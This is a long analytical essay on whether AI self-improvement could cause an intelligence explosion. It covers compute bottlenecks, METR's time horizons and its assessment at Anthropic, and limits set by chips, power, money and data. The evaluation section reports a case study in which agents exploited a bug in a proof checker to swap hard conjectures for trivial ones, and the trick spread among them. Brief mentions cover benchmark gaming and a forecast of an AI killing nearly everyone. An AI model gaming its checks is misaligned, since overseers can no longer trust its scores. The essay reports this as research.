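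| Share of tasks automated | Cap if σ = 0 | Cap if σ = 0.5 | Cap if σ = 0.61 (Tadepalli's central value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

As the share of automated tasks (α) approaches 100%, the cap on output rises without limit, so automating the last few percent of tasks raises it more than automating all the others. At 100% the cap disappears, and the amount of AI labour limits output instead. AI labour also limits output before that point, because no company has an unlimited supply. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, AI labour equal to 100 times the human workforce raises output 55-fold, a little over half the cap.

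The cap is therefore a weaker objection if AI keeps taking over tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. At that rate, going from 90% to 99% automation takes about two and a half doublings, or eleven months at the pace of doubling he assumes. In 80% of his simulations, the tighter constraint was how fast AI becomes more efficient. Learning the true value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

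But Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, as he acknowledges, and a shortage of experiments could be worse than a shortage of people. People can move from the automated tasks to the others, which accounts for one of the two factors of ten in the cap of 100. Automation doesn't free up chips for experiments in the same way, because the chips that run experiments are already in use. If experiments make up a tenth of research and the company doesn't take chips from other uses, Tadepalli's way of combining tasks gives a cap of 10 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0, the cap is 1, so even unlimited AI labour brings no gain.

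### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per researcher, and the strength of that response gives σ. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to chip rental prices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate of 2.58 would make compute only a mild obstacle.

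Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growing size of AI models. A test that was informative in 2016 may be of little use for a model thousands of times larger, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the current best model. When they counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

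The two answers come from the same companies in the same years. The price of raw compute fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought far more compute per researcher, which is consistent with compute replacing people. But models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies paid for the experiments anyway, as you would expect if researchers couldn't do their work without them.

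Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. By their own account, this essentially assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which largely predetermines the estimate of zero. The higher estimate depends heavily on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just below the dividing line of 1 but too close to distinguish from it.

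How much scarce computing power slows progress depends partly on how small an experiment can be and still predict what happens at full size. If a test at a thousandth of the size is a reliable guide, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. But AI researchers would ease the bottleneck if they kept getting better at learning from small tests.

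There is some evidence that small tests miss a lot. Tadepalli draws on work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model supplied a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If that is right, a company that stopped increasing its training compute would lose most of the gains it usually gets from better algorithms. Tadepalli combines this result with three other estimates of efficiency progress, which don't separate out the effect of scale and are all at least ten times higher per year.

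### Multiplying the researchers

The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. They found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year over the four decades they studied.

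An AI company could multiply its researchers much faster than that. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the compute cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for 18 times as many AI researchers after about two years. If investment in chips also keeps growing as it has, they estimate a total increase of roughly tenfold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 15 months. They add that more advanced systems might need much more compute to run, which would slow this growth.

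This answers Bloom's finding well, but it doesn't resolve the shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm increases effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion. The company can train a larger effective model, but its near-frontier experiments have to grow to match. To run more of them, it would have to spend more on experiments relative to training.

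Better AI could also increase the supply of chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and three co-authors study these wider feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model of AI research, as Ord describes it, the amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, the step that made runaway growth possible in the growth equation. They then treat AI as one sector of an economy in which, as Tadepalli explains, advances in one sector spill over into research in others. For example, AI might improve chip design, and better chips would run more AI researchers and more experiments.

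Feedback loops that would each fade out alone can sustain one another. Burtsev proves this for a network of AI companies that learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each company alone would have a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains would shrink with each cycle, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so gains grow. A loop that runs through chip factories could strengthen self-improvement in the same way, but much more slowly than one that needs only new software.

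### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the most widely used evidence of how much of the research AI can already do. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

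A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

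By spring 2026 the best models had exceeded the test's range, which METR considered unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found in November that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

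In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time on the earlier tasks was about 196 days for the whole period from 2019 but only 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's estimate of eleven months to go from 90% to 99% automation assumes the faster pace. At the slower pace, the same step would take about 16 months.

The tasks are also more self-contained than most research and have clearer criteria for success. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, so a two-hour task is more like two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. METR found in earlier work that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

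The November report included direct tests of judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The first result matters more for self-improvement, which can stall without good evaluations. If people still have to design them, that work is one of the few remaining tasks that set Tadepalli's cap. But the result comes from one test of one skill, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tasks, said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

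### Inside Anthropic

Time horizons measure what AI can do, but not whether it speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR sent staff into Anthropic to find out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

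METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025 compared with before |
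|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Ord's warning about scales also applies, since progress that is twice as fast on this index needn't be twice as fast on another.

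The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

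Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation.

Anthropic had been more modest in its public risk report in August, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. A private version gave a less certain estimate, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning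 threshold for automated research.

### Whether compute is already a bottleneck

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far against the argument that scarce computing power would hold back self-improvement. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

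METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from the size of the acceleration that the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument are wrong. If research labour were nearly useless without more experiments, more labour couldn't have doubled the pace. In the table of σ values, a doubling is impossible at σ = 0 and would take unlimited labour at σ = 0.5. Davidson doesn't think this rules out a bottleneck that appears later, which he always found more plausible.

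His inference depends on labour having accelerated while compute didn't, which Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the explanation. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

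Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what this implies for total output. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, though some of his colleagues disagree. In Greenblatt's model, doubling labour while compute stays fixed makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The rest of METR's estimated doubling could come from a larger gain in productivity or from more compute, and Kwa's estimate doesn't settle which.

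If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic could have accelerated even under a severe compute bottleneck, because both inputs grew. The acceleration would then last only as long as the company could keep adding chips for experiments. Davidson has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion and thinks it "still could go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and he doubts that society could cope with that pace.

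## How far chips, electricity, money and data let AI scale

AI companies need more chips for training models as well as for experiments. Much of the past decade's progress came from training larger models on more data with more compute, and whether that can continue would matter even if AI never sped up AI research.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's error falls as its compute grows. The error usually measures how badly the model predicts the next word in text it hasn't seen. Some error would remain in even the best possible model, because nobody can always guess the next word. The rest, the reducible error, falls roughly as a power of compute:

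reducible error = a·C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

A small fall in a language model's average error in predicting words can mean a large gain in ability. Most words in a text are easy to guess from grammar and common phrasing, but a few depend on understanding, such as the answer to a sum or the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. Because there are so few of these words, a model that learns to get them right improves its average only slightly.

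Errors also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time does so in 35%. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparently sudden jumps in ability may come from how a test is scored rather than from a change in the model. They also warn that scaling laws have been accurate only over a limited range, and that some simple ones have broken down.

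### What makes effective compute grow

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues split its growth into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms achieve about 3 times as much with the same compute. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms nearer 6, which would double the total.

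If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5 times a year.

Newer figures suggest that hardware growth has already slowed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The DeepMind figures for hardware and spending imply 3.75-fold annual growth. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

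| What still grows | Growth per year | Years to reach 1,000 times today's effective compute | Years to reach 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's 2.5 for hardware and spending | 7.5 times | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 17 | 34 |

The row for 4.5 times is probably too optimistic, because the factors aren't independent. Experiments by Gundlach and co-authors suggest that if training compute grew more slowly, algorithms would improve more slowly too.

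The leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the chip industry has grown by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute about quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and these rates continued, they would use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in about three and a half years, and after that they could grow no faster than the chip industry.

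AI companies also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic production. Manufacturers could therefore make more logic dies for AI by making fewer for phones and laptops, but they would need new production lines to supply more memory and packaging.

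Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but it has since eased. A consultancy note, techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, cites a projection that the shortfall at TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Memory has become the scarcer part. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

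SK Hynix, the world's second-largest maker of memory chips, expects the shortage to last until 2030. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix benefits when buyers believe in a long shortage, so these contracts are stronger evidence than its forecast.

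Wang (2026), by contrast, describes investors' fears that record spending will end in a memory glut in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, and Howell (2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. If new factories caused the glut, AI companies could buy more memory for less, but if those companies caused it by cutting their orders, it would be a result of scaling having already slowed.

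Even when there are enough chips, they can sit idle while data moves between memory and the logic dies, and between the thousands of chips that share the work. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, chips could spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Training is especially prone to these delays because chips must repeatedly combine their results before continuing. In a 2024 study of whether growth could continue to 2030, Epoch AI called the limit these delays impose the "latency wall". Epoch AI considered power and chip production bigger obstacles, according to The Decoder.

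Recent hardware has improved for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index doesn't measure training, where the latency wall would matter most.

### Electricity and places to build

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical capacity every ten. Each watt therefore supports roughly 40% more computing every year.

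Planned sites fall a little behind this trend. On Epoch AI's list, the largest site at the start of 2028 will be Meta's Hyperion, with computing power equal to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Continued doubling every seven months would require about 5 million. The plans are only three or four months behind, though companies often finish late and have little time left to add a bigger site before then.

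Electricity could limit training at a single site sooner than across a whole country. In a 2024 study summarised by The Decoder, Epoch AI expected 1 to 5 gigawatts to be available by 2030 for training at one site, and 2 to 45 gigawatts for training spread across several regions. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If the record capacity for a single site keeps doubling every ten months from that level, it will pass 5 gigawatts in early 2028. Companies could then split training runs between sites, but this would make the communication problem worse.

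The consultancy Gartner expects access to power, rather than chips, to be the likely limit on AI data centres by 2030, according to *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). The International Energy Agency also sees grids as the bottleneck. It expects AI data centres' demand for power to double by 2030, adding about as much as Great Britain uses, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026).

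*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarizes an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, who expects logic chips and memory to be the limits by 2030. He doesn't expect electricity to be the limit in the United States, because he thinks the country can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades.

Long-range forecasts of electricity demand change too quickly to establish how far AI can scale. In July 2026 the research firm BNEF predicted that US data centres would need 194 gigawatts by 2035. Seven months earlier it had predicted 106 gigawatts, as James (2026) notes in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. A higher demand forecast also doesn't show that suppliers can meet that demand.

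Public opposition is a newer constraint. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

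When a county rejects a data center, the developer can try another county or another country. OpenAI plans to use a site in the United Arab Emirates that would hold the equivalent of 2 million H100s by 2028. But land with permits and a large grid connection is scarce, and each rejection removes some of it or delays construction. Since construction takes up to two years, local votes will probably affect capacity at the end of the decade more than they affect sites already under way.

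### Money

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. By June, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to invest more than their operations brought in. To keep increasing their investment, they have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders.

So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to it. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows the money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover much of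 the loss if Anthropic stops paying. The largest group of loans with this protection pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for loans that lack it and would be repaid later in a default.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information argues that capital, rather than compute, is already the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and calculates that meeting demand in 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion.

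Epoch AI has the better evidence for the near term, since Anthropic did get the money. But the deals rely on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, whose businesses depend partly on the AI boom, so the guarantees could lose value just when lenders needed them. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

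Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing of 2 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year if it lasted.

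Growth on that scale can't continue for long in an ordinary economy. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth would require total investment to more than double each year. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would then pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

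### The data wall

Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed larger models that had trained on too little text, which persuaded developers to increase model size and training text at the same rate. A developer with 4 times the compute would therefore train a model twice as large on twice as much text.

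The amount people write doesn't double every year, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. This limit is known as the data wall. Images, audio and video would postpone it, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

AI systems can generate synthetic data to make up for a shortage of training data, but using it naively fails. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, performance levelled off or got worse. A model tends to reproduce common patterns and miss rare ones, so each generation learns from a narrower sample than the last.

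Using AI models to generate training data requires a way to separate good output from bad, such as the automatic checks available in mathematics and programming. Simulations can also supply data. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a vast set of automatically generated tasks, repeatedly selecting useful records of agents performing tasks for the next round of training.

Developers already rely heavily on synthetic tasks and carefully selected data. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, later stages of training, often built around these methods, have begun to match or overtake general pretraining in compute use. They think the shortage of training text may slow progress without blocking it. That is convincing for subjects where answers can be checked automatically, but less so for skills such as judging an argument, where a model can't easily identify which of its answers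 are good enough to train on. Generating and checking data also takes compute, so a shortage of text adds to the demand for chips.

### Slowing, stopping, and stopping below the human level

People who argue about these limits often treat three claims as one: that growth in compute will slow, that it will stop, and that it will stop before AI reaches human level.

A slowdown around the end of the decade is likely unless AI transforms the economy first. Investment can't keep doubling every year, so the case for a slowdown doesn't depend on any one forecast of power or memory. The timing is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that every major trend could continue until 2030, and listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons a trend might not continue.

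Flat spending would not stop AI progress completely. Companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models on the hardware they had. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, even if growth slows by then. Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall fourfold a year, AI work that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

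Nobody knows how much effective compute a human-level system needs, so no forecast of chip or electricity supply can show that growth will stop below the human level. If it needs a thousand times today's effective compute, a halt to spending growth would delay it by less than two years at the rates in the table. If it needs a million times, the delay would be three or four years, or longer if algorithmic progress also slowed. If no amount of compute is enough with present methods, reaching the human level would require new methods.

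## Whether present methods stall near the human level

Some critics expect AI to level off because of how it is designed. They think no amount of compute would turn a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, into a superintelligence.

Newport writes that simply scaling language models "won't be nearly enough". AI companies answer that the models will invent whatever else is needed, which he dismisses as an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He also points out that AI is broader than language models, which contributed little to the systems that beat people at games, predict protein shapes and drive cars.

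Yann LeCun thinks a system that learns to predict words never acquires the understanding of the physical world that a child gets from looking at things and handling them. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which predict what will happen in a scene.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, and his co-authors argue that it is a mistake to treat an AI's behaviour as decisive evidence of intelligence. Very different processes can produce similar behaviour, and developers can often game benchmarks. The blog post *Everything Seems All Right When We’re Poisoning Pigeons in the Park* (2026) quotes their argument.

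Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept part of this view. They report a fairly broad consensus that the basic recipe of training a large network to predict human text, fine-tuning it and then freezing it can't reach AGI. But they distinguish "evolutions" of the recipe, such as adding a better working memory, from "paradigm shifts" that replace the network's design or the way it learns. Both sides think something is missing, but they disagree about whether companies can add it to what they already have. Companies no longer rely on scaling alone, and their systems already search through possible answers, run programs and practise on generated tasks.

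### Learning after training

A language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed after release. The model can use its context, the text available to it at that moment, but it keeps nothing between sessions except the notes it saved. An employee who spends a year at a company gets better at the job in ways nobody wrote down, whereas a model without notes is no better in its thousandth session than in its first.

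Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights while it is in use, but networks trained this way tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. More time to reason doesn't make up for the missing experience. Genewein and colleagues say that the performance of today's models levels off fairly quickly as they get more compute for reasoning.

This weakness is real, but companies have ways around it. They release new models often, and they can train each one on its predecessors' successful work. Searchable records let later sessions build on earlier ones, and whatever one copy writes down is available to every other copy, so copies can share experience more easily than any human workforce.

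Learning from records of what people did causes subtler problems. Text rarely indicates how sure its author was, so it is hard for a model to learn when to be unsure. A model may also mistake its own output for evidence. When a medical record shows that a doctor prescribed a drug, the prescription is evidence that the doctor had good grounds for it. A model that has learned from such records may write a prescription itself, then treat it as evidence that the diagnosis is certain. Genewein and colleagues list both problems among those that might require a major change of method. Newer models have reduced all the listed problems to some degree, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

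### The abstraction barrier

Another proposed defect is that language models inherit their concepts from people and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, calls this the abstraction barrier.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on scientific knowledge that predates Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. On this view, AI is passing one benchmark after another because it is mastering what people already know, and its progress beyond that may be much slower.

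A model trained only on what people had written by 1650 probably wouldn't arrive at general relativity, but neither would a person locked in a library that year. Scientists got there through two and a half centuries of telescopes, experiments and new mathematics. A fairer test would give the model instruments and let thousands of copies read one another's results.

Lerchner's own, more radical argument is that computation can't discover basic new concepts without an agent that experiences the world and connects symbols to it. This argument depends on a disputed view about experience, and any broad version of it is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without seeing any human games, and strong players have since studied its strategies. However, its programmers gave it the rules, and every game ended in a clear result.

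A weaker version of the argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of experience, is that AI might advance only as fast as experimental science. New concepts about the physical world have to be tested by experiment, and chemicals react and organisms grow at their own pace. This would slow AI down, but it isn't a reason to expect it to stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that even if each system did stop there, large groups of them might still outperform any human organisation.

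### The evaluation problem

Models can go beyond imitating people by trying things and learning from the results, but this requires a way to score those results. People can easily underestimate how much depends on the score.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. If its developer runs 1,000 independent attempts, about ten will be right, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. If a computer can check the answers perfectly, the developer can find the correct ones. Without a checker, the developer has no way to tell which answers are right.

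Most checkers are imperfect. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

The table shows this share for a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
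| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The same checker becomes less useful as the problems get harder. A company that trained its model on the accepted answers in the last row would mostly be teaching it to give wrong answers that the checker accepts.

The real situation can be worse, because AI agents under pressure to score well may find flaws in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. The study's researchers thought such whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been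 given that power.

Evaluation gets even harder once AI is better than people, because there are no human solutions to compare its work with, and human judges are too slow or can't understand it. Developers could have AI systems compete or set problems for one another. They could also evaluate systems on an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress, but feedback would be rare and slow. Genewein and colleagues regard a practical test of general superhuman ability as an unsolved problem.

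### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, has a more basic objection. He thinks it is a mistake to picture intelligence as something AI can simply have more and more of. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a spectator sport, and gave his arguments there instead.

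Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's argument about intelligence and replies to it. Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to superintelligence. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only from observation and experiment.

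The philosopher Tim Crane and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell share this view. Crane criticises the idea of a single scale in an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI doesn't think or reason like a human and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does.

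Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass people. He says this argument needs no dubious philosophical assumptions. He agrees that progress must level off eventually, but says there is "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", such as just below the human level.

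He also defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

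The comparison between AI generations is weaker evidence for a general factor than it seems. GPT-6 was trained with far more compute than GPT-2, so nearly everything improved at once. Phone cameras and batteries have also improved together, but that doesn't show that phones have a general factor. Alexander's conclusion doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, though. It follows if the abilities that matter most, such as research and planning, all keep rising past the human level, whatever the reason.

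Pinker's argument that knowledge requires observation and experiment is stronger. However clever a system is, it can't deduce the side effects of a new drug from first principles. But people face the same limit, so it doesn't explain why AI would stop at the human level.

Alexander is right that not knowing where the curve flattens is no reason to expect it to flatten just below the human level. Pinker's best reply is that human text might put the limit there. A perfect imitator of human writing might know more than any one of the people it imitates, but it would have no obvious way to reach ideas beyond them all. That reply is unpersuasive wherever a model can learn from results instead of imitation, as AlphaZero did. The evaluation problem therefore matters more to this dispute than whether intelligence is one thing or many.

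In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the argument with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's risk estimates as "moods with decimal points" in a satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. She awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and asks Alexander what the machine is supposed to be smarter at.

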